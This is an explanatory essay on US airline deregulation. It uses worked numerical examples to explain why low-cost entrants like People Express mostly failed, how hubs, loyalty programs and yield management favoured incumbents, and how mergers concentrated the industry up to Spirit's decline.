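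But most estimates suggest that regulation had raised airline pay by only 10 to 15 percent. If labor makes up 40 percent of an airline's costs, paying people 15 percent less saves just 6 percent. These estimates rely on how far wages fell after 1978. Some economists think they are too low, because deregulation also made strikes more costly for the established airlines, which kept wages from falling further. Before the Act, airlines had insured each other against strikes. When one airline's workers walked out, the others handed over the extra revenue they earned, minus their expenses. By 1970 every trunk carrier except Delta had joined this pact. The Act ended it, so an airline that provoked a strike by trying to cut pay now bore the whole loss, and its competitors kept the extra revenue.

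Even if the true wage gap was larger, new airlines also saved a lot by using each plane more intensively. People Express flew its aircraft for ten or eleven hours a day, about three hours more than the industry average. It also removed the first-class seats and galleys from its Boeing 737s, raising the number of seats from about 90 to 118.

Suppose a plane costs $7,500 a day to own. If it flies 7.5 hours a day with 90 seats, the ownership cost is $11.11 per seat for each hour in the air. If it flies 10.5 hours with 118 seats, the cost falls to $6.05. The extra seats also lower the cost of fuel and pilots per seat. These savings only help an airline that can sell the extra seats, which People Express did by charging very low fares.

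Simpler service also saved money. An airline that serves no meals needs no kitchens or caterers, and one that flies a single type of aircraft needs fewer spare parts and less training. Passengers gave up some comfort for lower fares. Borenstein and Rose note that airlines offering plusher service to everyone have not done particularly well, which suggests that most travelers preferred the lower fare.

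### Planes, crews and money

Planes had been scarce in 1978 and 1979, but the recessions of the early 1980s left established airlines with more aircraft and staff than they needed. When Braniff, a trunk carrier that had expanded too fast, stopped flying in 1982, its fleet and thousands of its employees became available at once. Older planes burned more fuel and needed more maintenance, but they were cheap to buy, which suited new airlines with little capital. Laid-off crews were already trained and experienced, and many would accept lower pay to fly again.

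Much the same happened before the 1990s wave, when Eastern and Pan Am both closed in 1991. *Start-Up Airlines*, a 1994 conference paper, called new airlines "a counter-cyclical phenomenon", meaning that they tend to appear when the industry is doing badly. The timing of the two waves fits this idea, but the early wave also followed the removal of a forty-year barrier and would probably have come in some form without a recession.

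If a new airline failed, its investors or lenders could sell the planes, but most of the money spent on other things was lost, so a founder still had to persuade people to take a considerable risk.

### The rise of People Express

Donald Burr was an executive at Texas International, a local service carrier. New Jersey Monthly recounts that he and a handful of colleagues left in 1980 to start their own airline. They raised about $25 million by selling stock to the public before the company had flown any passengers, and bought used 737s from the German airline Lufthansa.

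People Express chose Newark Airport in New Jersey, near New York City. Part of the airport's north terminal was run-down and cheap to rent, so the airline avoided the shortage of space that Laker had faced at Kennedy. Its first flights left in April 1981.

The company had no unions and made every employee an owner. According to Peterson, employees could also make operational decisions. It trained them for several jobs, so the same person could work at the check-in desk or in the cabin (AirlineGeeks, *Grounded*, 2025). These arrangements let it run with fewer people and supervisors, and gave the staff a direct interest in keeping costs down.

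People Express charged as little as $19 to fly from Newark to cities such as Boston, Syracuse and Cleveland, plus $3 to check a bag and between 50 cents and a dollar for a drink or snack. Korn Ferry, a consulting firm, says in a profile of the airline that the majors might charge ten times as much on these routes. That probably compares the cheapest People Express tickets with the majors' most expensive ones, but the difference was still large. Charging separately for bags later became normal across the industry. Peterson points out that airlines have a tax incentive to do this, because the 7.5 percent federal tax on tickets does not apply to such fees.

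At these prices, flying was often cheaper than driving, so People Express could fill seats with people who would otherwise have driven or stayed at home. This let it grow quickly without taking every passenger from a rival.

In 1983 People Express began flying a Boeing 747 between Newark and London for $149 each way. In 1985 it bought an older Denver airline called Frontier, from which the present Frontier later took its name. By then, four years after its first flight, People Express was one of the larger airlines in the country. A year later it was nearly bankrupt, and Burr sold it to Texas Air, the parent company of the airline he had left.

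### Fares and traffic before and after 1978

Fares were already falling and air traffic was already growing before deregulation, though its supporters often cite the trends after 1978 as proof of its success. Borenstein and Rose point out that in the decade before 1978, the average fare per mile fell by 2.1 percent a year after inflation, and passenger traffic, measured in miles flown, grew by 7.6 percent a year. Between 1978 and 1988, fares fell by 2.0 percent a year and traffic grew by 6.1 percent.

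The Act therefore did not visibly speed up either trend. It might still have lowered fares if the earlier trend would otherwise have slowed. Much of the earlier fall came from the switch to jets and then to larger jets, which airlines could make only once. The CAB had also begun to approve deep discounts, such as American's 1977 "Super Saver" fares, before the Act passed, so the end of the earlier decade reflects some reform.

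Longer trips are also a reason to discount the later figures. The average trip grew from 873 miles in 1979 to 1,067 miles in 2011. Longer trips cost less per mile, so the average fare per mile would have fallen somewhat even if no airline had cut the fare on any route.

A fairer comparison requires an estimate of what fares would have been under regulation. The CAB's old fare formula can provide one because the Department of Transportation has kept updating it for changes in costs and productivity. Borenstein and Rose calculated that actual fares in 2007 were 29 percent below the formula's estimate. They valued the difference at about $30 billion for passengers that year, but explained why the true gain could be much smaller.

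The table applies several corrections, one at a time, to an imaginary ticket with a formula fare of $100.

| Correction | Regulated fare | Actual fare | Passenger's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $71 | $29 |
| Leave out free and nearly free tickets | $100 | $74 | $26 |
| Assume regulated planes would be as full as in 2007 | $75 | $71 | $4 |
| Assume regulated airlines would give the discounts of 1977 | $85 | $71 | $14 |
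| Credit deregulation with part of the rise in productivity | $109 | $71 | $38 |

The smallest correction is to leave out tickets that cost $10 or less, most of which are frequent-flyer rewards. This raises the average fare by about 4 percent.

The correction for fuller planes matters most. The formula is based on airlines filling 55 percent of their seats, but in 2007 they filled 80 percent. Borenstein and Rose assume that 80 percent of a flight's costs stay the same regardless of how many people are on board. Fuller planes spread those costs over 45 percent more passengers, so the cost per passenger falls to 0.2 + 0.8/1.45, or about 75 percent of its former level. In their full calculation, this correction cuts the total gain to passengers by 84 percent. In 2011, planes were 83 percent full and actual fares were 26 percent below the formula's fares. When they repeated the calculation for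 that year, the same correction turned the gain slightly negative.

This correction is right only if regulated airlines would have filled their planes equally well. The half-empty planes of the early 1970s suggest they would not have, though better booking systems would probably have filled some of those seats under any rules. Empty seats also gave passengers more room and a better chance of a last-minute ticket, so a lower fare on a crowded plane is not entirely a gain.

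The correction for discounts removes about half of the gain. The formula gives the full coach fare, but many people paid less than that even under regulation. The economist David Richards found that average coach fares in 1977 were about 15 percent below the formula. Some of those discounts came from the CAB's early reforms, so it is debatable whether to count them as part of the old system. Simply adding this correction to the one for fuller planes would also be a mistake, because airlines use discounts to fill seats.

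The correction for productivity works in the opposite direction. The formula produces a lower fare when airlines become more efficient, even if competition is the only reason they did. Morrison and Winston allowed for this by raising the formula fare by 8.7 percent for the years after 1983. The table uses the same adjustment for 2007, on the assumption that it was still right.

A bigger uncertainty is how regulation would have changed if it had continued. The CAB might have rewarded airlines for cutting costs, as many electricity regulators later did with power companies. It might also have let them raise fares after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when they had far too many seats for the number of people willing to fly. Nobody can settle this with a better formula, so the $30 billion is best read as one estimate from a very wide range.

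### Who paid less

Not everyone paid less. About 26 percent of economy passengers in 2007 paid more than the formula fare for their route, and by 2011 nearly a third did. Fares fell more on long routes than on short ones. Airlines also began to charge very different prices for seats on the same flight, with the cheapest going to people who booked early and stayed over a Saturday night. Business travelers could seldom do either. By 2001, the standard deviation of an airline's fares on a typical route was nearly three-quarters of their average.

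National averages cannot separate the effect of the new airlines from that of the new rules, because established airlines were also free to cut fares. Evidence from individual routes is clearer. Borenstein and Rose cite several studies, including Goolsbee and Syverson's work on Southwest, that found substantially lower average fares where a low-cost airline competed. The number of domestic flights also nearly doubled between 1984 and 2011, and the number of airport pairs with nonstop service rose by more than 60 percent, though small regional jets flown for the established airlines account for part of that increase.

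The low-cost airlines thus had much lower costs than their rivals and a product passengers wanted. Borenstein and Rose find it puzzling that most failed anyway.

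## Why most of the new carriers failed

Of the 47 airlines that had entered by 1984, only seven were still flying in 1990 and two in 2007. Borenstein and Rose count 48 exits between 1984 and 1987, though that figure includes some legacy carriers. The airlines that entered in the 1990s did little better, with three of 18 still operating in 2007. In *Competition without Apology*, Kleit calls deregulation a great success but accepts that its supporters were wrong to expect new carriers to fill the skies.

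Young companies often fail, and industries that many companies enter are usually ones that many leave. Established airlines also disappeared, but more slowly. Nine of the 23 legacy carriers (39 percent) were still in the domestic market in 2007, compared with 4 percent of the early entrants. It is puzzling that low costs did not protect the newcomers better.

### Liquidation, merger and Chapter 11

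In a liquidation, an airline stops flying, sells its planes and pays its creditors what it can. Passengers may be left with worthless tickets, while rivals pick up its customers and sometimes its gates. In a merger, the flights may continue under another name, but passengers have one fewer airline to choose from. A merger doesn't necessarily mean the airline had succeeded, because some mergers rescued companies that had nearly run out of money.

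Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating and renegotiate its debts while a court holds off its creditors. Five of the seven largest US airlines in 2007 had been through Chapter 11 at least once. American Airlines, one of the two exceptions, filed in 2011 and also kept flying.

Accounts differ on how airline bankruptcies usually end. Dempsey (2008), in *The Financial Performance of the Airline Industry Post-Deregulation*, counted more than 170 since 1978 and wrote that most of the airlines were liquidated. Borenstein and Rose wrote that the majority survived or merged. They may disagree because they had different numbers of very small carriers in mind.

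Airlines outside bankruptcy complained that bankrupt competitors pushed fares down. In the early 1990s, executives at United, American and Delta, all of which later went bankrupt, urged the Department of Transportation to revoke bankrupt airlines' certificates, arguing that these airlines were no longer fit to hold them.

In a 1995 study, Borenstein and Rose found that airlines tended to cut fares before filing for bankruptcy, but healthy competitors did not follow and the cuts were generally brief. In 2003 they studied service at airports where a bankrupt airline had operated and found no detectable change at small or large airports. At medium-sized ones, total flights fell by less than half the number the bankrupt airline had offered. Other airlines generally moved quickly into the routes it gave up.

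### How a hub fills planes

Under the CAB, most airlines flew point to point, on routes the Board had awarded one at a time. After 1978 the established airlines quickly rearranged their routes into hub-and-spoke networks. In these networks, flights from many cities (the spokes) arrive at a central airport (the hub) at about the same time, passengers change planes, and the flights leave again.

An airline with a hub and ten spokes can sell trips between 55 pairs of cities. Ten pairs join the hub to a spoke, and 45 join one spoke to another. An eleventh spoke adds 11 pairs, and with 40 spokes the total is 820.

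Connecting passengers through a hub makes it much easier to fill a plane. Suppose that 30 people in a spoke city want to fly to the hub city each morning, and two want to go to each of 40 other cities on the network. The hub airline can put all 110 of them on one flight. A new airline that flies only between the spoke and the hub can compete for just 30 of them. Even if it wins them all, it cannot fill a 118-seat jet unless its fares are low enough to attract new travelers.

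New airlines in the 1990s chose busy routes and charged very low fares, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Airline Competition at Hub Airports and Complaints of Unfair Conduct* (1999). Many of these routes began at a major airline's hub, where fares were high and demand for cheap tickets seemed unmet.

A large hub airline does not have lower costs per passenger simply because of its size. Borenstein and Rose report that if an airline carries 10 percent more passengers on the same network, its total costs typically rise by about 8.5 percent, so the cost per passenger falls slightly. If it doubles both its traffic and its network, the cost per passenger stays about the same. *Policies for the Deregulated Airline Industry* (1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, also found that size helped airlines more in attracting passengers than in lowering operating costs.

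One attraction of a hub is that the airline can offer several flights a day to a city whose residents would fill only one, and business travelers will pay for the choice. Few airports have the space or traffic for two large hubs, so the airline that builds one usually has little competition there.

But hubs are not always profitable. Planes spend time on the ground waiting for connecting passengers, and the waves of arrivals cause congestion. In the late 1980s, airlines raced to open hubs and later abandoned several, including those at Nashville, Raleigh-Durham and Kansas City. Southwest made money consistently without a formal hub system, and for many years it avoided direct competition at airports that another carrier dominated. A new carrier could do without a hub, but it took a serious risk when it competed at another airline's hub.

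### Loyalty programs, travel agents and reservation screens

Michael Levine, the legal scholar who had compared California's fares with those in the East in 1965, later worked at the CAB under Kahn and ran New York Air, one of the new carriers. In a 1987 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, he explained how an airline could use its dominance at an airport to deter entry. Its better schedule attracts local travelers, especially those on business, and its loyalty program and payments to travel agents make them harder for a competitor to win.

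American introduced the first major frequent-flyer program at the start of the 1980s, and other airlines quickly copied it. These programs reward travelers for flying mostly with one airline, because the value of the prizes rises faster than the number of miles flown.

Suppose a traveler makes 20 trips a year and receives a free ticket worth $400 after the twentieth. A new airline offers a lower fare on a route that accounts for five of those trips. If the traveler switches, they make only 15 trips on the old airline and lose the free ticket. That loss equals $80 for each of the five trips, so the new airline has to undercut the old one by more than $80 a trip to win this customer.

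A business traveler may not care about the lower fare, because the employer pays for the ticket and the traveler keeps the reward. In 1988 and 1989, for example, Eastern gave passengers $50 gift checks as they boarded its shuttle, and Continental handed $50 bills to customers on expensive tickets.

Travel agents had similar incentives. They still sold more than 80 percent of tickets until the late 1990s, although *Confessions of an Airline Deregulator* (The American Prospect, 1992) reports that supporters of deregulation had believed agencies were obsolete. Commissions were usually about 10 percent of the fare, so an agent earned $20 on a $200 ticket and $7 on a $70 one. Large airlines also paid bonuses, called commission overrides, to agents who sent them enough business. An agency in a hub city could easily reach the hub airline's target, and each customer it sent to a newcomer put the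 bonus at risk.

Travel agents looked up flights on computer systems that belonged to airlines, mainly American's Sabre and United's Apollo. *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*, a business case study, explains that the owner could list its own flights first even when another airline's were cheaper or more direct. It could also charge competitors for a better position. A busy agent might never reach the screen that showed a new airline's fare. Federal rules restricted this bias in 1984 and again in 1992.

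Screen bias was therefore a bigger problem for the first wave of entrants than for the second. Loyalty programs and overrides lasted longer than screen bias did. The Transportation Research Board distinguished advantages that give travelers something they want, such as free trips, from those that seem unrelated to an airline's service or efficiency, such as overrides.

### Matching a low fare on some of the seats

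A new airline could still hope that high-cost competitors could not match its low fares. Yield management removed much of that protection. Airlines using this method forecast demand for each flight and decide how many seats to sell at each price, so that cheap advance tickets do not take seats that late-booking travelers would pay more for.

In this invented example, the established airline's 150-seat flight costs $12,000, or $80 per seat. The new airline's 120-seat flight costs $6,000, or $50 per seat. The gap between the large airlines and People Express was about the same. The new airline charges everyone $70, so it needs 86 passengers to make a profit.

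| Established airline's response | Passengers and fares | Revenue | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match $70 on every seat | 120 at $70 | $8,400 | Loses $3,600 |
| Match $70 on 70 restricted seats | 50 at $200 and 70 at $70 | $14,900 | Makes $2,900 |

The established airline cannot afford to match the fare on every seat, but it can easily afford to do so on some. The newcomer is then no longer the only airline advertising that fare. If it loses so many bargain hunters that only 75 passengers remain, it takes in $5,250 and loses $750 on the flight, even though its cost per seat is much lower than the established airline's.

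This works only if business travelers stay with the established airline at $200. More flights and a good loyalty program would give them a reason to stay, so the advantages reinforce one another. If the newcomer's schedule is good enough to attract them too, the established airline may have to cut all its fares.

American estimated in the early 1990s that yield management added about $500 million a year to its revenue, or roughly 5 percent. Borenstein and Rose point out that a gain of this size is comparable to the industry's entire profit margin.

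### The fall of People Express

People Express ran into most of these problems. In January 1985, American introduced "Ultimate Super Saver" fares, which nearly matched People Express's prices for passengers who booked well in advance and accepted restrictions. Other large airlines did the same. People Express had built its business on a simple fare structure and had no comparable system for saving seats for late, high-paying customers.

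Burr later blamed American's yield management for the collapse, saying that People Express had been profitable until American could use the technique in all of its markets. The timing partly supports him, since the new fares appeared well before the airline ran out of money, though a founder might prefer this explanation to one that blames his own decisions.

Burr's purchase of Frontier late in 1985 made matters worse. Frontier was a unionized airline with higher costs and traditional service, and United and Continental also had hubs at its Denver base. The purchase put People Express in competition with two larger airlines and took away its cost advantage. Frontier kept losing money and shut down in August 1986. Burr sold People Express to Texas Air, which folded it into Continental early in 1987. The exit statistics count the sale as a merger.

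Fuel prices and recession are poor explanations for this failure, because fuel prices plunged in 1986 and the industry had made money in the two previous years. That leaves competitors' new fares and the company's rapid growth, which are hard to separate. Burr had a reason to expand. A larger network would have given People Express its own connecting passengers and made it less dependent on travelers who cared only about price, but he had to pay for the network before it could protect the company.

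Southwest grew much more slowly. Borenstein and Rose credit its survival to careful expansion, tight cost control and close attention to its employees. This makes overexpansion a plausible cause of other entrants' failures, but it is easy to diagnose in hindsight, and the same growth might have looked bold if People Express had survived.

### When a fare cut is predatory

New carriers often accused established airlines of predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out a competitor and raising prices once it has gone. A large airline might find this worthwhile even if it never recovered the loss on that route, because a reputation for fighting newcomers might keep others away from its other routes.

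Predation is hard to prove because it looks like competition while it is happening. American courts have generally compared a company's prices with its average variable cost, which includes costs that rise with output, such as fuel and some labor, but not fixed costs.

Suppose an established airline responds to a newcomer by adding a flight that brings in $8,000. The flight costs $12,000, but $4,500 of that is for aircraft and overheads the airline would have to pay for anyway. The flight loses $4,000 if all costs count, but makes $500 if only the avoidable $7,500 counts.

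Now suppose the plane had been making $3,000 above its avoidable costs on another route, so the airline gave up $2,500 by moving it. An economist would normally count that $2,500 as a cost, but average variable cost mostly leaves it out.

The Department of Transportation tried to take such sacrifices into account. In April 1998 it proposed guidelines on how major airlines could respond to new ones at their hubs. It would investigate if a major airline gave up revenue compared with a reasonable alternative and did any one of three things:

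- added capacity and sold a large number of seats at very low fares;
- carried more local passengers at low fares than the newcomer had seats;
- carried more local passengers at low fares than the newcomer did.

A reasonable alternative could be to match the newcomer's fares without greatly increasing the number of cheap seats. The guidelines would therefore have let airlines use yield management much as in the earlier example, and a newcomer could still have failed against a competitor that followed the guidelines.

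A Transportation Research Board committee doubted that officials could apply the proposal reliably. A major airline serves thousands of markets and probably has spare capacity somewhere, so it is hard to tell afterward where a plane would have earned more. The airline might also have to cut its fares across the board if the newcomer's cheap, unrestricted tickets appealed to business travelers.

The Department gave the committee 32 relevant complaints from 1993 to 1999. Sixteen alleged sharp fare cuts and large increases in capacity, and ten concerned access to airports, including allegations that major airlines were hoarding gates. The remaining six mostly involved marketing and joint ticketing. The committee looked closely at 12 cases of fare cuts and added seats, including five that the Department had picked out. All 12 involved a route under 1,000 miles long from a major airline's hub.

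This is good evidence of where the conflicts happened, but not of how many were predatory, and the committee did not intend its review to be conclusive. The Department also noted that major airlines seldom responded so aggressively to Southwest. The major airlines may have expected Southwest to outlast them.

The Department never adopted the guidelines. The Consumer Federation of America's *Freeing Public Policy from the Deregulation Debate* argues that airlines have abused their market power, but that the debate should not be about restoring the old regulation of prices and quantities.

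The Justice Department sued American in 1999, alleging that it had added flights and cut fares on routes from Dallas-Fort Worth to drive out small competitors such as Vanguard, and had reduced service and raised fares after they left. A federal judge ruled for American in 2001 without a trial, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2003 because the government had not shown that American's prices were below an appropriate measure of cost.

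The ruling shows how hard it is to win such a case, but not that American's response was harmless. An airline could pass the courts' cost test and still drive out a more efficient competitor. The complaints and the lawsuit also date from the 1990s, so they are weak evidence about why so many airlines disappeared between 1984 and 1987.

### Recessions, fuel and the controllers' strike

Airline profits swing widely with the economy. According to Dempsey, the industry lost $1.4 billion from 1981 to 1983, $13 billion from 1990 to 1994, and $35 billion from 2001 to 2006. But his yearly figures add up to a profit of about $2 billion from 1984 to 1987, when 48 carriers left. Most of that wave of exits came during a recovery, though the recession of the early 1980s may have weakened some of the carriers.

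Borenstein and Rose explain that a change in demand has a large effect on airline profits because airlines cannot store unsold seats or quickly cut their costs. They cannot quickly shed planes or renegotiate wages, and fuel is close to a fixed cost once the schedule is set, because one more passenger adds little to the amount a plane burns. Demand is also volatile. Between 1961 and 2005, the standard deviation of annual growth in airline demand was 6.6 percent, two to three times the figure for gasoline, coal or electricity.

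They tested this explanation with a simple model of the industry from 1990 to 2007, using its actual changes in demand and fuel costs. They assumed that airlines could pass on only half of an unusual change in fuel costs, and that only 30 percent of an unexpected change in demand would affect the number of passengers, with the rest affecting fares. They also treated 30 percent of costs other than fuel as fixed. The model produced swings in profit nearly as large as the real ones. The percentages were plausible guesses, so the result shows that ordinary rigidities could cause the swings, but not how much each one contributed.

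Borenstein and Rose found little evidence for a rival theory that airline competition is inherently unstable, partly because the largest airlines do not have especially low costs. In that theory, one airline can serve a whole network most cheaply, but a competitor can profitably take a few of its routes. The large airline may then be unable to cover the cost of the rest, and its collapse starts the cycle again. Economists call this situation an "empty core".

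Dempsey puts more of the blame on deregulation. In the 1970s, he argues, airlines went through a recession, a glut of large new jets and an 89 percent rise in fuel costs in a single year, yet no major airline went bankrupt. In 1990, fuel costs rose by only 29 percent, and several major airlines went bankrupt. The industry's average net profit margin fell from 2.8 percent between 1955 and 1977 to 0.5 percent in the first decade of deregulation. Even Kahn wrote in 1988 that deregulation bore "substantial responsibility" for the poor profits.

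Dempsey was vice chairman of the company that owned the new Frontier, which filed for bankruptcy shortly after he wrote the article. His comparison is fair for bankruptcies, but it makes airlines look financially safer under regulation than they were, because the CAB steered valuable routes and merger partners to struggling airlines. Borenstein and Rose agree that average earnings fell after 1978, but after adjusting for inflation and the industry's growth, they did not find that profits had become much more volatile.

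Swings in demand are more dangerous for a small company with little cash. A large airline may be able to borrow or sell assets until demand recovers, though planes sell for less in a downturn because other airlines are trying to sell theirs too.

The air traffic controllers' strike of August 1981 was another shock. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers, and the FAA limited flights at busy airports while it rebuilt the workforce. The limits made it harder for new airlines to add flights but also restrained the growth of established competitors. People Express had been flying for only about three months when the strike began, but it still grew quickly. In *Eight Years of U.S. Airline Deregulation*, Spencer and Cassell (1987) treat the strike partly as a sign that the government's attitude toward unions had changed.

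### Braniff, Eastern and Pan Am

Three well-known legacy carriers also failed, which makes it difficult to blame everything on the disadvantages of being new.

*The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, an enthusiast's history from Yesterday's Airlines, says Braniff expanded rapidly before its collapse in 1982 because it believed regulation would return and wanted to claim as many routes as possible first. If so, Braniff misjudged the law as well as demand. Its expansion also coincided with a recession and high fuel prices.

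Established airlines hurt each other by entering one another's routes. *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?*, an early assessment, suggests that Eastern's entry into coast-to-coast routes did more to start the price wars there than low-fare newcomers such as World Airways did.

In 1979, Eastern carried more passengers than any other airline in the noncommunist world. *Unscrambling the Eggs* (van der Horst, 2009), a history thesis, traces its fall to four decisions. Eastern bought Braniff's South American routes, and in 1983 its chairman, Frank Borman, gave its mechanics large raises. In 1986 Eastern sold itself to Frank Lorenzo, the head of Texas Air. Lorenzo then set out to break the mechanics' union. Eastern lost $1.1 billion in 1990 and closed in January 1991.

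Pan Am closed that December. It had entered deregulation without a domestic network to feed its international flights. The bombing of Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 and the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 reduced demand for international travel, and the Gulf crisis also raised fuel prices.

Van der Horst compares Eastern with Delta, which was slightly smaller in 1978 and had a similar route network. Both had their largest hub in Atlanta and faced the same recessions and fuel prices. Delta kept good relations with its employees, built new hubs, and bought Western Airlines and later many of Pan Am's assets. It became one of the country's three main airlines.

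The comparison between Eastern and Delta suggests that management mattered a great deal, and that a large hub could not make up for high costs and a severe labor conflict. But Delta had historically been more profitable than Eastern, and van der Horst describes Eastern and Pan Am as the weakest major airlines at the start of deregulation, so Eastern had less room for expensive mistakes.

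## Mergers and the return to a few large airlines

Delta survived partly by buying other airlines, and its largest competitors grew the same way. A merger reduces passengers' choice more when fewer other airlines fly the routes that both companies served.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, or HHI, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. If three airlines carry 50, 30 and 20 percent of the passengers on a route, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. If the two smaller airlines merge, each remaining airline has half the passengers, and the HHI rises to 0.50. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, which here is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.12.

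Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. An HHI of 0.50 is equivalent to two equal airlines, and 0.38 to about 2.6.

The HHI can be calculated for a route, an airport or the whole country, and the results can move in different directions. Suppose eight airlines of equal size each have one route to themselves. The national HHI is 0.125, but the HHI on every route is 1. If mergers reduce the eight airlines to four, and each of the four flies all eight routes, the national HHI doubles to 0.25 while the HHI on each route falls to 0.25. Something like this happened after 1978, when the established airlines entered one another's routes.

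An airline may carry 70 percent of the passengers at its hub and still face a strong competitor on flights to another airline's hub. People traveling between two smaller cities can often connect through any of several hubs, each dominated by a different airline.

Passengers depend most directly on competition on their own route, since an airline that doesn't fly there is no use to them. Concentration at an airport also matters because it affects who controls the gates. National concentration can matter too, because two airlines that compete on hundreds of routes may hesitate to start a price war on any of them.

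### Routes and airports since 1979

Borenstein and Rose calculated the average HHI on domestic routes.

| Period | Average route HHI | Equivalent number of equal airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 1986 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Mid-2000s | about 0.52 | 1.9 |

The average route was therefore more competitive in the mid-2000s than at the start of deregulation, but less so than in 1986. These figures end in 2007, before the mergers that created today's largest airlines.

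Hubs account for part of the rise in concentration after 1986. Routes to and from 12 major hubs were slightly less concentrated than the national average until the mid-1980s. By 1989 their HHI averaged 0.51, compared with 0.42 on other routes. The gap then narrowed, and by 2007 the other routes were more concentrated.

Several studies from around 1990 found higher fares at airports where one airline dominated. Some airlines and researchers replied that these airports have more business travelers, who pay more everywhere. Borenstein and Rose give two reasons to doubt this. First, an airline that can charge people more because they are less sensitive to price is still using market power. Second, most of the studies behind the reply identified leisure travelers by their discount tickets. An airport where few people buy discount tickets will have high average fares, but that doesn't explain why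 so few people buy them.

Passengers at a hub may still be better off overall, because they get more flights than their city would otherwise support. Fares also became more similar across airports. Borenstein and Rose compared fares at the 50 largest airports with the national average for trips of similar length. The standard deviation of the differences fell from 23 percent in 1996 to 13 percent in 2007, about what it had been in 1979. The decline coincided with the growth of Southwest and other low-cost airlines, though nobody had established the cause.

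### The mergers of the 1980s

Congress had planned to give merger review to the Justice Department, but in 1984 it assigned the job to the Department of Transportation until the end of 1988. The Justice Department could only advise. In 1986 it opposed Northwest's purchase of Republic and TWA's purchase of Ozark. Northwest and Republic both had hubs at Minneapolis-St. Paul, and TWA and Ozark both had hubs at St. Louis. The Department of Transportation approved both purchases.

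It reasoned, in line with contestability theory, that other airlines could enter if the merged ones raised their fares. According to Borenstein and Rose, mergers peaked when antitrust policy was relatively lax and officials found this argument more credible. The argument was weakest at hubs, where new entrants had the most trouble competing.

Other mergers joined airlines whose routes overlapped less. Delta bought Western, and American bought AirCal. USAir bought Piedmont and Pacific Southwest, the California airline whose low fares advocates had cited in arguing for deregulation. Texas Air bought both Eastern and People Express.

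The Justice Department took over merger review in 1989. From about 1990, nearly all the mergers that went ahead involved at least one airline in extreme financial distress. Airlines usually withdrew other proposals, such as a merger between United and US Airways, when the government threatened to oppose them.

Many airlines formed partnerships instead. Under code-sharing, each partner sells tickets under its own name for some of the other's flights, but the partners must normally set their prices independently. Borenstein and Rose cite research on the alliance between Northwest and Continental which found that connecting passengers gained, but passengers on the partners' nonstop flights paid more, and these losses offset the gains.

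### From seven large airlines to four

In 2007, seven airlines each carried at least 5 percent of domestic traffic: American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, Southwest, United and US Airways. By 2013, three mergers had reduced them to four.

| Year | Merger | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | America West and US Airways | Allowed it while US Airways was in bankruptcy |
| 2008 | Delta and Northwest | Allowed it |
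| 2010 | United and Continental | Allowed it after Continental gave Southwest slots at Newark |
| 2011 | Southwest and AirTran | Allowed it |
| 2013 | American and US Airways | Sued, then settled in return for slots and gates |

Delta and Northwest flew mostly different nonstop routes, as did United and Continental. Such mergers raise the national HHI much more than the average route HHI, and they let the combined airline sell connections that neither could offer alone. They also remove a potential competitor. Gayle and Wu found that incumbents felt most threatened by airlines with a hub at one end of a route, which suggests that losing a potential competitor can raise fares even where the merging airlines had never competed.

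In the year to July 2026, Delta had 17.9 percent of domestic traffic, American 17.7 percent, United 17.2 percent and Southwest 17.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Airline Activity*. Together they had 69.9 percent. Alaska came next with 7.1 percent, followed by JetBlue with 4.6 percent.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (2026) measures these shares in revenue passenger-miles. One revenue passenger-mile is one paying passenger flown one mile, so long flights count for more than short ones. Airlines rank differently by seats. American scheduled the most in December 2026, ahead of Southwest and Delta (OAG's *US aviation market briefing* (2026)). The Bureau lists regional airlines such as SkyWest and Envoy separately, although they mainly fly for larger airlines, so its figures somewhat understate the share of the largest four.

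The Bureau's shares give a national HHI of about 0.13. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18. The industry as a whole is below that threshold, but the average route was far above it even in 1986, when routes were least concentrated.

Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, would like to merge with American. American turned him down earlier in 2026, but ch-aviation's *United CEO says American Airlines merger could get approval* reports that he renewed his interest in November. At current shares, the merger would create an airline with about 35 percent of domestic traffic and raise the national HHI by 0.06, to roughly 0.19.

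### JetBlue's attempt to buy Spirit

JetBlue agreed in July 2022 to buy Spirit for $3.8 billion. It said the deal would create a national low-fare competitor to the four largest airlines. The combined airline would have had about a tenth of domestic traffic, much less than any of the four.

The Justice Department sued to stop the merger of JetBlue and Spirit because of its effect on individual routes. It argued that Spirit forced other airlines, including JetBlue, to lower their fares wherever it flew. JetBlue also planned to refit Spirit's planes with fewer seats. William Young, a federal judge, blocked the merger in January 2024 and dedicated the ruling to Spirit's loyal customers.

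The government had already won a case in 2023 against JetBlue's partnership with American in the Northeast. Reason, a libertarian magazine, says the merger decision helped doom Spirit. It also cites the industry writer Gary Leff, who thought buying Spirit would have been a mistake for JetBlue, but only because the government had ended the partnership that gave JetBlue access to larger markets.

Two other mergers of smaller airlines went through. Alaska bought Hawaiian in September 2024, after promising the Department of Transportation to protect customers' loyalty points and keep important flights within Hawaii. Allegiant completed its purchase of Sun Country in May 2026. CAPA's *As Allegiant and Sun Country embark on a new chapter* calls it the first merger of two niche low-cost carriers.

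### How Spirit closed

Spirit adopted its no-frills model in 2007 and began charging a fee for nearly everything beyond the seat. This worked well for years, and its traffic grew by almost 21 percent in 2012. The large airlines then introduced "basic economy" tickets, which offered a low fare with few extras. Delta described its version as a fare to match Spirit's, according to Airways Magazine (2026). American had used much the same tactic against People Express in 1985. Michigan Public's *Spirit Airlines tried to be the Dollar General of the skies* (2026) concludes that the big airlines beat Spirit with its own strategy.

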